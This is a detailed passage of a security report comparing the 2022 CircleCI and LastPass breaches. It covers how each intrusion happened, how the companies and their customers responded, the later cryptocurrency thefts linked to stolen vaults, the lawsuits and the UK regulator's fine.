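CircleCI's antivirus software did not detect the malware. The files that CircleCI later told customers to search for included a disk image, PTX-Player.dmg, and an application, PTX.app. Both are macOS formats, so the laptop was probably a Mac. SecurityWeek's *CircleCI Hacked via Malware on Employee Laptop* (2023) called the program an information stealer, the usual term for malware that collects saved logins and sends them to its operator. CircleCI reported only that the program could steal session cookies.

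The engineer had logged in through SSO and completed MFA. The malware copied the session cookie, and the intruder used it from another location to impersonate the engineer. CircleCI published eight IP addresses the intruder had used and named the providers as three hosting companies and Mullvad, a commercial VPN service. The session therefore kept working on a different computer and network.

Reading the customer databases required a production access token, and generating these tokens was part of the engineer's regular duties. The intruder could therefore use the stolen session to generate a token and read the databases with it. CircleCI describes this as escalating access, which usually means gaining permissions an account does not have, but here the engineer's own permissions were enough. CircleCI had no further check at that step that would have stopped someone with a stolen session,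 and it added one after the breach.

The CircleCI intruder was hard to notice because they could reach production by doing what the engineer did at work. At LastPass, by contrast, Amazon's monitoring raised an alert in August because the intruder tried commands that the developer's account could not run. CircleCI later found signs that the intruder was looking around its systems on 19 December, and it dates the copying of data to 22 December. It has no record of the intruder in production after that day. The first warning it describes came from a customer a week later.

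The intruder copied data, including customers' environment variables, tokens and keys, from what CircleCI calls a subset of its databases and stores. CircleCI did not say how large the subset was or how many customers had data in it.

### Why encryption at rest did not help

CircleCI had encrypted all the data the intruder copied, but the intruder also extracted the encryption keys from the memory of a running program.

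When a job needs a stored secret, a program at CircleCI fetches the encrypted record from the database, decrypts it and passes the secret to the job. Because jobs start at all hours, the program has to keep a usable decryption key in memory.

Operating systems let users with enough privileges read another program's memory, because engineers need this to diagnose faults. An intruder with the same privileges can search that memory for keys. CircleCI did not disclose which process the intruder read, or how.

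Encryption at rest protects data only from someone who has the files but not the keys. The CircleCI intruder was inside the live systems that decrypted customers' data, and so could reach both. A hardware security module would have protected the last key in the chain, but not the keys and secrets that the program held in readable form.

CircleCI wrote that the keys enabled the intruder to "potentially access the encrypted data". It could not check whether the intruder had done so, because a thief with the files and the keys can decrypt everything on their own computer, which leaves no trace at CircleCI. But someone was misusing a CircleCI customer's token within a week of the theft, which is strong evidence that the intruder decrypted at least some of the data.

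### From the first warning to the last token

On 29 December a customer told CircleCI about suspicious activity involving its GitHub OAuth token. Many companies keep their source code on GitHub, and an OAuth token lets CircleCI act there on a customer's behalf, for example to fetch the code it will test. By 30 December CircleCI, working with GitHub, had learned that an outsider had obtained the token.

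The table gives CircleCI's timeline in UTC, with the days counted from the infection on 16 December and the copying on 22 December.

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened | Days since infection | Days since copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 December | A customer reports suspicious GitHub activity | 13 | 7 |
| 31 December, 04:00 | CircleCI starts replacing all customers' GitHub tokens | 15 | 9 |
| 4 January, 16:35 | CircleCI shuts off the engineer's access | 19 | 13 |
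| 4 January, 18:30 | CircleCI shuts off production access for nearly all employees | 19 | 13 |
| 4 January, 22:30 | CircleCI finishes replacing production machines that the intruder might have reached | 19 | 13 |
| 5 January, 02:30 | CircleCI tells customers | 20 | 14 |
| 5 January, 03:26 | CircleCI cancels all project API tokens | 20 | 14 |
| 6 January, 05:00 | CircleCI cancels older personal API tokens | 21 | 15 |
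| 6 January, 10:15 | Atlassian finishes replacing tokens for Bitbucket, its rival to GitHub | 21 | 15 |
| 7 January, 07:30 | CircleCI finishes replacing GitHub tokens | 22 | 16 |
| 12 January, 00:00 | AWS finishes notifying customers whose access keys may be affected | 27 | 21 |

The theft was already a week old when the customer warned CircleCI. Even an instant response could not have prevented it, but could have shortened the time for which the stolen secrets still worked. Customers learned of the danger two weeks after the theft, and about half of that delay came before anyone had warned CircleCI.

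Between 31 December and 5 January, CircleCI was replacing every customer's GitHub token but had not told customers to replace their other secrets. CircleCI says it did not yet know whether the problem went beyond one customer. That is reasonable, since a single token can also leak from the customer's own systems, and telling every customer to replace everything would have created a lot of unnecessary work if only one was affected. Replacing the GitHub tokens took customers little work by comparison. But whether CircleCI could have known more by 31 December depends on what it and GitHub found in their logs that week, which neither company has published.

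By 4 January CircleCI had worked out how the intruder got in. That day it shut off the engineer's access, and 1 hour and 55 minutes later it did the same for nearly every other employee, although it had no evidence that any other account or device was compromised. It finished replacing the production machines four hours after that, and told customers another four hours later.

CircleCI cleaned the machines before telling customers. This delayed the warning, but it was meant to keep customers from storing new secrets on a system that the intruder could still read. They would have had to replace those secrets again, as happened at LastPass when the new AWS access key went into a vault that the intruder could open. CircleCI told customers that anything they entered after 5 January was safe.

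CircleCI sent the notice at 18:30 on a Wednesday in California, which was the middle of the night in Europe. When customers asked why it came so late, chief technology officer Zuber (2023) replied in *CircleCI security alert* that the company had customers in almost every country and no time was good for all of them, so it had sent the notice as soon as it could.

Gergely (2023) pointed out in *CircleCI's unnoticed holiday security breach*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, that an intruder who wanted to go unnoticed would choose the winter holidays. CircleCI had laid off 17% of its staff, about 100 people, on 7 December, and did not answer when Gergely asked whether any of them worked in security. Gergely drew no conclusion from the layoffs, and nothing published since shows that they mattered. Gergely guessed that CircleCI had discovered the problem on 2 or 3 January, but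 the company's timeline, published eight days after the newsletter, put the first warning on 29 December.

CircleCI also changed the dates that customers had to check. It first told them to search their logs for unauthorised access from 21 December, but its incident report of 13 January moved the start back to 16 December, the day of the infection. The earlier window covered the copying but not the reconnaissance on 19 December. If CircleCI's record of the intrusion is complete, no one could have used the stolen data before 22 December, so the extra days were a precaution against gaps in that record.

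### How the malware arrived, and who sent it

CircleCI did not say how the malware got onto the laptop. The file name PTX-Player suggests a program presented as a media player, which the engineer might have installed believing it was genuine. Customers could search their own engineers' computers for the same files, but they could not learn which download, message or website to warn people about.

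CircleCI also did not say how long the stolen session lasted, so it is unclear how much a shorter session could have helped. The intruder was active on 19 and 22 December, but they could have generated a production token on the first date and used it on the second, after the session had ended. CircleCI did not explain why its monitoring had missed the copying, although it said it had since added alerts for the patterns of behaviour it found.

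CircleCI did not identify the attacker in its report. In *North Korea Threat Landscape Update*, an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast released on 24 January 2024, Microsoft analyst Matthew Kennedy attributed the breach to a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Jade Sleet and the US government calls TraderTraitor. He said the group used the breach to get into the systems of CircleCI's customers. He also attributed to the group a breach at JumpCloud, which manages logins for other businesses.

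Kennedy gave no evidence for the attribution on the podcast. Microsoft may well have had unpublished evidence, since it investigates many intrusions and can compare the tools and servers used in them. Other researchers' work on the group is consistent with the attribution but does not establish it. *TraderTraitor*, a history of the group by the cloud security company Wiz, covers the JumpCloud breach but does not list CircleCI among the group's attacks.

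Wiz describes a group that steals cryptocurrency for the North Korean state and often targets software developers first. Between 2020 and 2022 its members posed as recruiters and persuaded employees of cryptocurrency companies to install working applications that contained hidden malware. In February 2025 the group infected the Mac of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, and used stolen AWS session tokens to bypass MFA and get into the company's cloud account. From there it stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit.

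An application disguised as a media player and a stolen session on an engineer's Mac would fit this pattern. But many criminal groups steal session cookies, so the resemblance is weak evidence. The public has not seen Microsoft's grounds for attributing the breach to North Korea, so the attribution is best treated as the company's considered view.

### Every stored secret presumed stolen

CircleCI told all customers of its hosted service to assume that the intruder had every secret they had stored there. The warning did not apply to customers who ran CircleCI's software on their own servers. CircleCI could cancel or replace some credentials itself, but most of the stolen secrets gave access to other companies' systems, which it did not control.

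The table shows how the work was divided, according to CircleCI's *Rotating Secrets for January 4th Incident* (2023).

| Kind of secret | What it opened | What CircleCI or its partners did | What the customer had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Bitbucket OAuth tokens | The customer's source code | Replaced or expired all of them | Nothing for GitHub; log in again for Bitbucket |
| Project and personal API tokens | The customer's CircleCI account | Cancelled those created before 5 January | Create new ones and update any program that used them |
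| Environment variables, including those shared between projects | Cloud accounts, databases and other outside services | Asked AWS to notify owners of affected AWS keys | Replace each one at the outside service, then store the new value |
| SSH keys, which programs use to log in to servers and code stores | Servers and code | Nothing | Delete and recreate each key in CircleCI and on the system it opened |
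| Runner tokens | The connection between CircleCI and a customer's own build machines | Nothing | Create new tokens and restart the service that used them |

Two days after the first notice, Zuber clarified that deleting an AWS access key from CircleCI does not stop the stolen copy from working, because Amazon still accepts it. Customers had to cancel the key at Amazon, create another and store the new one with CircleCI. Customers who reached their cloud accounts through OpenID Connect's short-lived tokens had no permanent credential to replace for those accounts.

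Customers had difficulty even listing their secrets, because the web application hides stored values and they had to work out from each variable's name which account it gave access to. *CircleCI Cybersecurity Incident Hunting Guide* (Karmi, Czudnowski and colleagues, 2023), from the security company Mitiga, advised them to put every name in a table, mark each one when they had replaced its secret, and check what each secret permitted so that they could investigate the most powerful ones first.

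The work could spread far beyond CircleCI, as it did at the UK's Ministry of Justice, which published a log of its response, *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023). The ministry's Cloud Platform runs many teams' applications on a shared group of machines divided into separate areas. Teams gave CircleCI access to accounts that could install software in their areas. Some of those accounts could also read every secret in the area, and the ministry found that teams had shared accounts between areas. One credential stored at CircleCI could therefore expose secrets that had never been stored there.

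The ministry declared the incident at 08:56 on 5 January, about six and a half hours after CircleCI's notice, and decided to replace every secret on the platform. It first replaced the credentials of CircleCI's accounts, then the AWS keys in the areas that CircleCI could access, and then all other AWS keys. Next it published instructions for teams to replace their remaining secrets, and finally it cleaned up keys that its automated records did not cover. It finished on 1 February, 27 days after declaring the incident.

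Other customers lost working time. Gergely spoke to a fast-growing company whose infrastructure teams shut down all their automated builds while they replaced secrets, then spent a few days building the company's first system for rotating them. SecurityWeek reported that the cloud monitoring company Datadog had found an old private key for signing software packages, along with its passphrase, among the secrets exposed in the breach. Datadog had left both within reach of the same thief, much as LastPass had done with its engineer's vault and the means of unlocking it. Computers use such signatures to check that a package comes from its stated maker, so a thief with the key and passphrase could have passed off a malicious package as Datadog's. By 12 January, Datadog had seen no sign that anyone had taken or misused the key.

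### Finding out whether a thief had used them

Karmi and colleagues warned customers that, besides replacing their secrets, they had to look for intruders in every service connected to CircleCI, such as GitHub and the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An intruder who had used a stolen credential in December could already have copied data or created a new account for later. Replacing the credential would stop its further use but would not reveal that earlier activity.

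Gaps in these services' default logs made the search harder. GitHub kept records of people copying code with its standard tools for only seven days. A customer who read CircleCI's notice on 5 January and checked GitHub immediately could see this activity back to about 29 December, so the records from the first week after the theft were already gone. Amazon kept records of account changes for 90 days, but by default it did not record who read or wrote files in S3. Google mostly did not record who read data unless the customer had turned that logging on, and Microsoft's activity log did not cover read requests. Several of the most likely uses of a stolen key, such as downloading a customer's files, could therefore leave no trace in the customer's logs.

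By 13 January fewer than five customers had told CircleCI that someone had used the stolen data to enter their other systems. CircleCI acknowledged that it could not know whether the data had been misused elsewhere. The figure includes only customers who had found an intrusion, connected it to CircleCI and reported it within nine days of the notice, so the true number may have been higher.

Any secret that a customer missed would stay dangerous for as long as it worked. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) describes credentials stolen in the first half of 2026 that other groups were still using months later.

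### The tools CircleCI released

CircleCI wrote new tools while customers were already replacing their secrets. *New CircleCI features for secure secrets management* (Schmitt, 2023) describes the most important, Env-Inspector, which CircleCI published on 5 January. An administrator runs it to list all the secrets the organisation has stored, with each secret's project and creation date. The list includes names and other identifying details but not the values, so it can't leak the secrets.

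On 9 January CircleCI began to show when a customer had last changed each shared environment variable. Until then, a team with hundreds of variables had no simple way to confirm through CircleCI's programming interface that it had replaced them all. The same day CircleCI changed the fingerprints it used to identify SSH keys. A fingerprint is a short value calculated from a key, which lets people compare keys without handling the keys themselves. CircleCI had been using an older type of fingerprint than GitHub displayed, so customers could not match a key in one service to the same key in the other.

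CircleCI also let customers on its free plan download audit logs, which record who created or changed secrets, projects and keys. Customers could use these logs to detect an intruder who had logged in to their CircleCI account, but not someone using a stolen AWS key directly at Amazon. Zuber advised customers to concentrate on the logs of the systems that their secrets gave access to.

The first version of Env-Inspector missed some secrets. If a customer had renamed a project, or deleted it from GitHub but not from CircleCI, its variables could remain stored at CircleCI without appearing in the web application. On 13 March, 67 days after first telling customers to replace all their secrets, CircleCI updated the program to find these variables. The intruder could still have held a working credential from an abandoned project, even if the customer had followed the January instructions carefully.

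## 2022 to 2026: what the stolen data was used for

CircleCI's customers could make a stolen secret useless by replacing it, but LastPass's customers could not disable the stolen copies of their vaults. A stronger master password chosen in 2023 protected only the vault on LastPass's servers. The copy stolen in 2022 still opened with the old password, which the thief had years to guess.

### What each guess costs

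Someone who has copied a vault can guess its password offline, where no server can slow them down, lock them out after a few wrong attempts, or ask for a second proof. They combine a likely password with the customer's username and run the combination through the same one-way function that LastPass's software uses, for as many rounds as the account's settings require. They then try the resulting encryption key on the vault. If the output is readable, they have the right password, and otherwise they try the next one.

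The number of rounds therefore determines how much computing each guess takes. LastPass has raised its default from 100,100 to 600,000 since the breach, according to the ICO. The username acts as a "salt", an extra input that gives two customers with the same password different keys, so a thief has to start again for each vault. This gives the thief a reason to start with the most promising vaults, and the readable website addresses in the backups showed which customers used a cryptocurrency exchange.

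KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site about computer crime, cites experts who say that powerful systems can try millions of passwords per second, but does not give the number of rounds per guess. The table assumes a machine that computes 100 billion rounds per second, or about a million guesses per second at 100,100 rounds per guess. A thief with twice the equipment would need half the time, but the ratios between the figures would stay the same.

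| Master password | 5,000 rounds | 100,100 rounds | 600,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the billion likeliest passwords (time to try them all) | 50 seconds | 17 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 8 random lowercase letters (average time) | 87 minutes | 29 hours | 7 days |
| 12 random lowercase letters (average time) | 76 years | 1,500 years | 9,100 years |
| 12 random letters and digits, in both cases (average time) | 2.6 million years | 51 million years | 307 million years |

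Adding one random lowercase letter to a master password protects a vault better than raising the rounds from 100,100 to 600,000, because the letter multiplies the thief's work by 26 and the extra rounds multiply it by about six.

On these assumptions, LastPass's estimate of "millions of years" is right for the bottom row of the table, where a computer picked the characters at random. But its twelve-character minimum for new accounts did not require random characters. A pet's name followed by a date can be twelve characters long and still be among the first billion guesses, which take 17 minutes.

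Some older accounts had weaker protection because LastPass had raised the default to 100,100 rounds in 2018 without moving every existing account to it. One test account from before the change still had 5,000 rounds and an eight-character password in early 2023. Some accounts still used a single round, so each guess took about 100,000 times less computation than under the default. The researchers quoted by KrebsOnSecurity found strong signs that LastPass had never upgraded many of its older customers, but they did not say how many.

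### How researchers connected the thefts to LastPass

Seed phrases were the most valuable things in many vaults. A seed phrase is a series of words from which wallet software calculates the keys that control a person's cryptocurrency. Anyone who has it can move the money from any computer without logging in or completing MFA, and no bank can reverse the payment. The owner has to create a new wallet and move the money there before the thief does, because a wallet's seed phrase cannot be changed like a password.

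In September 2023, KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that security researchers had noticed similarities between a series of large cryptocurrency thefts. The thieves laundered the money through particular exchanges in much the same way each time, and often sent several victims' funds to the same wallet. Cryptocurrency transactions are public, so the researchers could work backwards from a shared wallet to people who had not yet reported anything, and interview them. One person they found this way worked at Chainalysis, a company that helps police trace stolen cryptocurrency.

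Two of the researchers, Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan, worked with dozens of victims. None appeared to have suffered the attacks that usually come before a large cryptocurrency theft, such as a takeover of their email account or phone number. All had stored a seed phrase in LastPass's "Secure Notes" before the 2022 breach.

LastPass had millions of users, so some victims of any series of thefts would have used it by chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why every victim had kept a seed phrase there, particularly those whom the researchers found through the blockchain and questioned afterwards. The argument would be weaker if the researchers had excluded victims who did not use LastPass, and the published accounts do not describe how they handled such cases.

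The victims' passwords are further evidence that the thieves cracked the stolen vaults. According to KrebsOnSecurity, many victims had fairly simple master passwords and were among LastPass's earliest customers, whose vaults were the easiest to crack. Malware on the victims' own computers would have stolen from people with strong master passwords just as easily. Early customers may also have been more likely to own cryptocurrency bought when it was cheap, which could help explain why so many of them were victims, but not why the victims had weak passwords.

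### The $150 million theft

The largest theft that investigators have linked to the breach happened on 30 January 2024, when someone stole about $150 million in cryptocurrency from a person the US court filing calls "Victim-1". According to ZachXBT, a blockchain investigator who first reported the theft, the victim was Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple.

On 6 March 2025, federal prosecutors in northern California announced that they had seized about $24 million, roughly a sixth of the stolen money. They had filed a forfeiture complaint, a request for a court to let the government keep property connected to a crime. A US Secret Service agent wrote in the complaint that investigators had probable cause to believe that the thieves had used a password stored in the victim's online password manager and had also attacked the password manager itself.

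The agent cited FBI agents investigating the password manager's breaches, who had said that thieves used data from several victims' vaults to get into their accounts and steal cryptocurrency. The agent also cited how quickly the thieves dispersed the $150 million, which suggested that several people were working together, as in the other cases. Security Affairs' *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches* adds that investigators found no evidence that anyone had hacked the victim's devices. It also reports that they did not name the password manager, but wrote that it had suffered major breaches in August and November 2022, which matches LastPass.

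This is the strongest official support for the link, but probable cause, the standard for a search warrant or an arrest, is well below what a criminal conviction requires. The agent relied on conversations with the FBI, and the passages that KrebsOnSecurity quotes do not show what the FBI based its conclusion on. Bax took the complaint as corroboration of the researchers' findings, but it would be weaker corroboration if the FBI had drawn on those findings, which had been public for 18 months.

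### Following the money through a mixer

Bax said that ZachXBT and SEAL 911, a volunteer group that helps victims of cryptocurrency theft, had reported another wave of thefts in December 2024. *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach*, published by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs in December 2025, estimates that thieves took and laundered more than $28 million in late 2024 and early 2025, and about $7 million more in a wave identified in September 2025. TRM Labs thinks this total of $35 million is likely only a fraction of the losses.

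TRM Labs began with patterns the thefts shared. The thieves loaded stolen Bitcoin keys into the same wallet software, so their transactions had the same technical features. They quickly exchanged other cryptocurrencies for Bitcoin, moved the money through addresses they used only once, and deposited it into Wasabi Wallet.

Wasabi hides the source of money with a method called CoinJoin, which combines payments from many people into one transaction. An observer can see what went in and what came out, but not who received whose coins. If ten people each put in one coin and ten new addresses each receive one, nothing in the transaction itself shows which address belongs to which depositor.

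Mixing hides less when someone sends a large amount through it in a short time. TRM Labs treated the thefts as one campaign and compared all the thieves' deposits with groups of withdrawals. One group closely matched the deposits in total value and timing, and some withdrawals came within days of the thefts. The company concluded that the thieves themselves had done the mixing, and traced the money to two Russian exchanges, Cryptex and Audia6. The US Treasury sanctioned Cryptex in 2024. Audia6 received money linked to the thefts as late as October 2025.

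TRM Labs does not explain how it connected the first thefts to LastPass, and its case that the others came from LastPass vaults depends on that connection. If some of those first thefts had another source, the method would still trace the money correctly, but the total would include thefts unrelated to the breach. The technical features it names, SegWit and Replace-by-Fee, are common in Bitcoin transactions, so they narrow the search without identifying anyone. The company calls a coincidental match between the deposits and withdrawals statistically unlikely, but its matching technique is proprietary, and it gives no probability that others could check.

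The exchanges and TRM Labs' intelligence on wallets before and after the mixing suggest that Russian cybercriminals were involved, but TRM Labs says it cannot yet confirm who broke into LastPass. The people who emptied the wallets may have bought or been given the vaults, so even identifying them with certainty would not establish who carried out the 2022 intrusions.

### What the ICO and LastPass dispute

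On 20 November 2025, eight months after the US filing, the ICO wrote in a decision that it had seen no evidence that the intruder had read the encrypted data in customers' vaults. In a footnote, it stated that LastPass's encryption had prevented the intruder from doing so.

The ICO was investigating how LastPass had protected the personal data of individual UK customers, not cryptocurrency thefts. A thief who guesses a master password offline does it on their own equipment and leaves no trace in LastPass's or Amazon's logs, so those logs could not have shown the ICO whether any vaults had been opened this way. The footnote is right about the moment of the theft, when the data was still encrypted, but encryption could not prevent someone from opening a vault later if its master password was weak.

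LastPass told KrebsOnSecurity in March 2025 that its law enforcement partners "have not made us aware of any conclusive evidence" connecting cryptocurrency thefts to the breach. That is compatible with the court filing, because probable cause requires less than conclusive evidence. Conclusive evidence would probably have to come from the thieves, for example a confession or a computer containing decrypted vaults, and nobody has published any.

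Thieves still probably opened some of the vaults. Researchers and federal agents both reached that conclusion, the victims had the types of accounts that are easiest to crack, and calculations show that cracking them was affordable. It is much less certain how many vaults they opened, or whether every theft with a similar pattern began with LastPass. Monahan estimated in 2025 that thieves had taken "hundreds of millions of dollars". The $150 million theft and TRM Labs' two waves total about $185 million, and each of those figures depends on an attribution that could be wrong.

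### Settlements without a finding on the thefts

Customers sued LastPass in the United States and Canada, and both cases settled without determining whether the breach had caused the thefts. In the American case, the parties asked the federal court in Massachusetts for preliminary approval of the settlement in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement*, 2025). The LastPass settlement website's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains who could claim what. Silvestre's *Canadians have days left to claim up to $500* (2026) describes the Canadian terms.

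| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Total | At least $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million for cryptocurrency losses | US$3 million, including legal fees and other costs |
| Payment without proof of loss | $25 for holders of paid accounts with data in the vault; a further $100 for Californians who had stored certain kinds of data, including on free accounts | None |
| Compensation for time spent | None separately | Up to C$170.05 for five hours |
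| Documented losses | Up to $300 for ordinary costs and $10,000 for fraud or identity theft, instead of the $25 | Up to C$500 |
| Cryptocurrency losses | Up to $900,000 per person | Claims accepted |
| Deadline for claims | 2 July 2026 | 23 June 2026 |
| Court approval | Final hearing set for 14 July 2026 | 18 February 2026 |

LastPass denies wrongdoing in both countries, and according to the American website, no court has found it liable. Under the American settlement, a neutral appointee called a special master decides each cryptocurrency claim with help from a blockchain expert. The decision is final, and claimants give up the right to sue LastPass separately over the same loss.

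The American fund for cryptocurrency losses is small compared with the alleged thefts. It is less than half of the $35 million that TRM Labs traced, and it could cover only 18 claims at the $900,000 maximum. Lawyers may ask for up to 35% of each valid claim. If they received the full 35% and victims claimed the whole fund, about $10.6 million would be left for victims, before deducting the cost of deciding the claims. If valid claims exceed the money available, every payment will be reduced. Someone who had lost several million dollars therefore had a reason to opt out of the settlement and sue alone. The opt-out form included a question about whether the person had stored cryptocurrency credentials in LastPass and believed that the breach had led to the theft of the cryptocurrency.

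The sums are small for most customers. LastPass had about 1.1 million accounts in Canada, of which at least 218,000 are thought to have been empty. Divided among the rest, the Canadian settlement comes to about US$3.40 per account before legal fees. Only people who filed a claim share the money, so the actual payments may be larger.

### What CircleCI's intruder did with customers' secrets

There is much less public evidence about how the secrets stolen from CircleCI were used. The company had heard of fewer than five affected customers by mid-January 2023. The Microsoft analyst who said the intruder had got into customers' systems did not name the customers or describe what the intruder took.

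CircleCI advised customers to search GitHub's audit records for "repo.download_zip", a command that downloads a whole code repository as a compressed file. CircleCI did not say that the intruder had run it. But it had probably seen the command used, because the first warning came from a customer whose GitHub token was being misused, and CircleCI worked with GitHub on the investigation.

Source code would have been a sensible target because, as at LastPass, it may contain credentials for other systems or show an intruder which systems are worth attacking next. Replacing the GitHub token stopped further downloads, but customers also needed to replace any secrets in code the intruder had already copied.

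The only known effect on CircleCI customers whose responses are public, such as the UK's Ministry of Justice, was the work of replacing secrets. They could finish that work, but thefts linked to LastPass's vaults were still going on in 2025, three years after the breach.

### Replacing what was inside the vault

Many of the secrets inside a LastPass vault were replaceable too. A customer who had changed every saved password by January 2023 would have left the thief with only the old ones. Much of the other stolen data could not be replaced. The American settlement's conditions for Californians suggest that people keep social security and passport numbers, medical information and even genetic data in their vaults. A person can't replace a medical history the way they can a passport. A company also can't cancel a copied file, whether it holds customer records, source code or the weights of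 an AI model (the learned numbers that make it work).

In December 2022, LastPass advised only customers with weaker settings to change their saved website passwords. A customer who did only that would still have had cryptocurrency in a wallet whose seed phrase was in the stolen Secure Notes. LastPass repeated in March 2023 that the intruder might try to guess master passwords. But Monahan said two years later that the company had still not alerted customers that the secrets in their notes might be at risk, and that it could have prevented millions of dollars in losses by encouraging them to replace their credentials. According to Bax, some people did move their cryptocurrency to new wallets after the researchers' findings appeared in September 2023, about a year after the thief took the vaults.

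## 2023 to 2026: the fixes, the regulator's findings and what would have stopped each breach

LastPass employees could link their personal and work vaults until 22 May 2023, nine months after an intruder used one engineer's master password to open both. The company finished issuing work phones, the last step in moving work off personal devices, on 31 December 2024. CircleCI tightened access to its production systems within days of tracing its intruder, but announced only plans for larger changes.

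### What LastPass changed

The ICO lists the changes in its penalty notice, based largely on letters from LastPass's lawyers. Employees now get a company computer and phone. They may not use these for personal matters or work on their own devices, with two exceptions. With approval, an employee can use a personal computer to view a virtual desktop, a machine that the company runs elsewhere. An employee with permission to use a personal phone may install only the app that approves logins, and may not keep company data on the phone.

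LastPass also gave every employee a hardware key for logging in, and began scanning its source code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. It added software that filters the websites employees can visit, looks for unpatched programs on company machines and controls the use of powerful accounts. It also added "deception technology", which usually means decoy files or credentials that raise an alarm when an intruder opens or uses them.

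Some changes dealt with LastPass's slow response. In October 2022, its security staff had emailed an alert to a list made up almost entirely of GoTo employees. LastPass added its wider security team to that list, set up its own incident response team and replaced the response plan it had inherited from GoTo.

None of these changes explicitly splits the keys to the backups between people. The software for privileged accounts might, but the ICO does not describe how LastPass set it up.

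LastPass's ban on linking personal and work vaults covers only its own staff. In November 2025 the company still let administrators at its business customers recommend or require that employees link the two. Administrators can also forbid linking.

### What CircleCI changed

CircleCI described its changes on 13 January 2023, nine days after it shut off the affected engineer's account. It had limited production access to a small group of employees and added step-up authentication for them, which requires fresh proof of identity before a sensitive action, even from someone already logged in. CircleCI said the extra step would help keep out an intruder with a stolen session that had passed MFA.

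CircleCI also set its antivirus and device-management software to block the behaviour it had seen in the malware. That will help less against a different program, but the company also planned to trust sessions less after login, add authentication factors and renew employees' access more often. It wanted to make permissions "more ephemeral" as well, so that a stolen token would be less useful. If an engineer has production access only while doing a particular job, a thief who steals the session on another day gets much less.

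For customers, CircleCI planned to replace GitHub tokens periodically and to move to a type of GitHub connection with narrower permissions. It was also considering tokens that expire automatically and warnings about unused secrets. It gave no dates.

### The UK penalty

On 20 November 2025 the ICO fined LastPass UK Limited £1,228,283 under the UK GDPR, which requires companies to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. The ICO found that LastPass had let senior employees open their work vaults over the internet from unmanaged personal devices, and had let employees link their work and personal vaults so that a single master password opened both. It judged the two failings negligent rather than intentional, and dated them from 31 December 2021, when LastPass separated from GoTo, to the end of the phone rollout three years later.

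LastPass had disregarded public advice on both points. In November 2019 the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations buying a password manager to keep home and work passwords well separated. LastPass had begun promoting linked accounts to businesses six months earlier. The centre's framework for assessing organisations also lists privileged users doing administrative work from devices their employer does not manage as a sign of failure.

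In its defence, LastPass pointed to its rules for remote access to the internal network and its enrolment of employees' phones. The ICO found these measures insufficient. MFA protected the work vaults, but the intruder had bypassed it with the trusted-device cookie, and LastPass still let employees open the vaults on personal devices. LastPass also stressed that the most confidential data, the contents of customers' vaults, had stayed encrypted. The ICO gave the company considerable credit for that and classed the infringement as low in seriousness.

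The ICO rejected two other arguments from LastPass. LastPass wanted its cooperation to count in its favour, but the ICO considered that it had done only what the law requires. LastPass also asked the ICO to base the fine on LastPass's turnover alone. The ICO instead used the turnover of LMI Parent, the holding company that owns LastPass and GoTo, because LastPass had not shown that it acted independently of its owner.

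The legal maximum fine was 4% of the group's annual turnover. For an infringement of low seriousness, the ICO starts at between 0% and 10% of the maximum, and it chose 5% for LastPass. It then took off 30%, citing the encryption, the controls LastPass already had and its improvements since. The final fine implies a starting point of about £1.75 million and a maximum of about £35 million.

The 30% cut explains only part of the fall from the £2,696,745 that the ICO proposed in May 2025. Most of the fall, about £940,000, came before the ICO applied the cut, and the ICO does not explain it. LastPass argued its case in July and supplied new group accounts in August, and either could have led the ICO to lower the figure.

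The fine was about 8.5% of LastPass UK's 2023 turnover, or about 75 pence for each of the 1.6 million people in the UK whose data the intruder copied. The low seriousness rating depended partly on the vaults not having been decrypted. The ICO left the encrypted vault data out of its assessment of seriousness and found no evidence of financial harm to customers, although US investigators had by then linked a $150 million theft to the stolen vaults. The same rating would have been hard to justify if the ICO had accepted that link.

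The ICO (2025) urged other businesses, when it announced the fine, to restrict access to specific groups of users wherever they identify a risk. Information Commissioner John Edwards said the regulator still encourages people to use password managers.

### The engineer or the system

CircleCI wrote in its report that although an intruder had exploited one employee's laptop, "a security incident is a systems failure", and the company was responsible for building enough layers of protection.

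Public accounts of the LastPass breach focused more on the engineer. Plex told reporters that the engineer had never installed a fix released more than two years earlier, and LastPass emphasized the home computer and the third-party software. These statements are true, and the engineer could have prevented this particular break-in by updating Plex.

The ICO nevertheless held LastPass responsible because it had allowed the engineer to open a vault full of production keys on a computer whose software it did not control. The engineer was following company policy, and nothing published suggests that the LastPass developer or the CircleCI engineer broke a rule either. An employer with hundreds of staff should expect someone to miss an update or open the wrong file, so it needs controls that still work when this happens.

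CircleCI and the ICO both called the attacks sophisticated, which makes a failure easier to excuse. Extracting encryption keys from a running program takes skill. Stealing a session cookie takes much less, according to Delitz (2025), whose *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* describes ready-made programs that criminals can buy to do it. A company whose engineers can reach production should treat cookie theft as an ordinary risk.

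### The two breaches side by side

The table uses the ICO's dates for LastPass and CircleCI's own dates for CircleCI.

| | LastPass | CircleCI |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised computers | A developer's company MacBook and a senior engineer's home desktop | An engineer's laptop, probably a Mac |
| What the intruder took from them | Use of the developer's login; the engineer's master password and trusted-device cookie | A session cookie for SSO |
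| What the intruder finally copied | Backups of customer records and vaults | Customers' environment variables, tokens and keys |
| Where the decryption keys were | The backup key, encrypted, in the source code; the key to that key in four engineers' vaults | In the memory of a running program |
| Days from infection to first copying | 7 from the home computer (8 from the first alert about the developer's laptop) | 6 |
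| Days from first copying to first warning | 57 | 7 |
| Who noticed | Amazon's automatic monitoring | A customer |

Both intruders began copying customer data within a week of infecting the engineer's computer that gave them access to it. A monthly access review or key replacement could easily have come too late.

Neither company's staff noticed the copying. A customer alerted CircleCI because the thief had started using what they stole. If the thief had waited, CircleCI might have learned of the theft much later.

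### Nine controls against three computers

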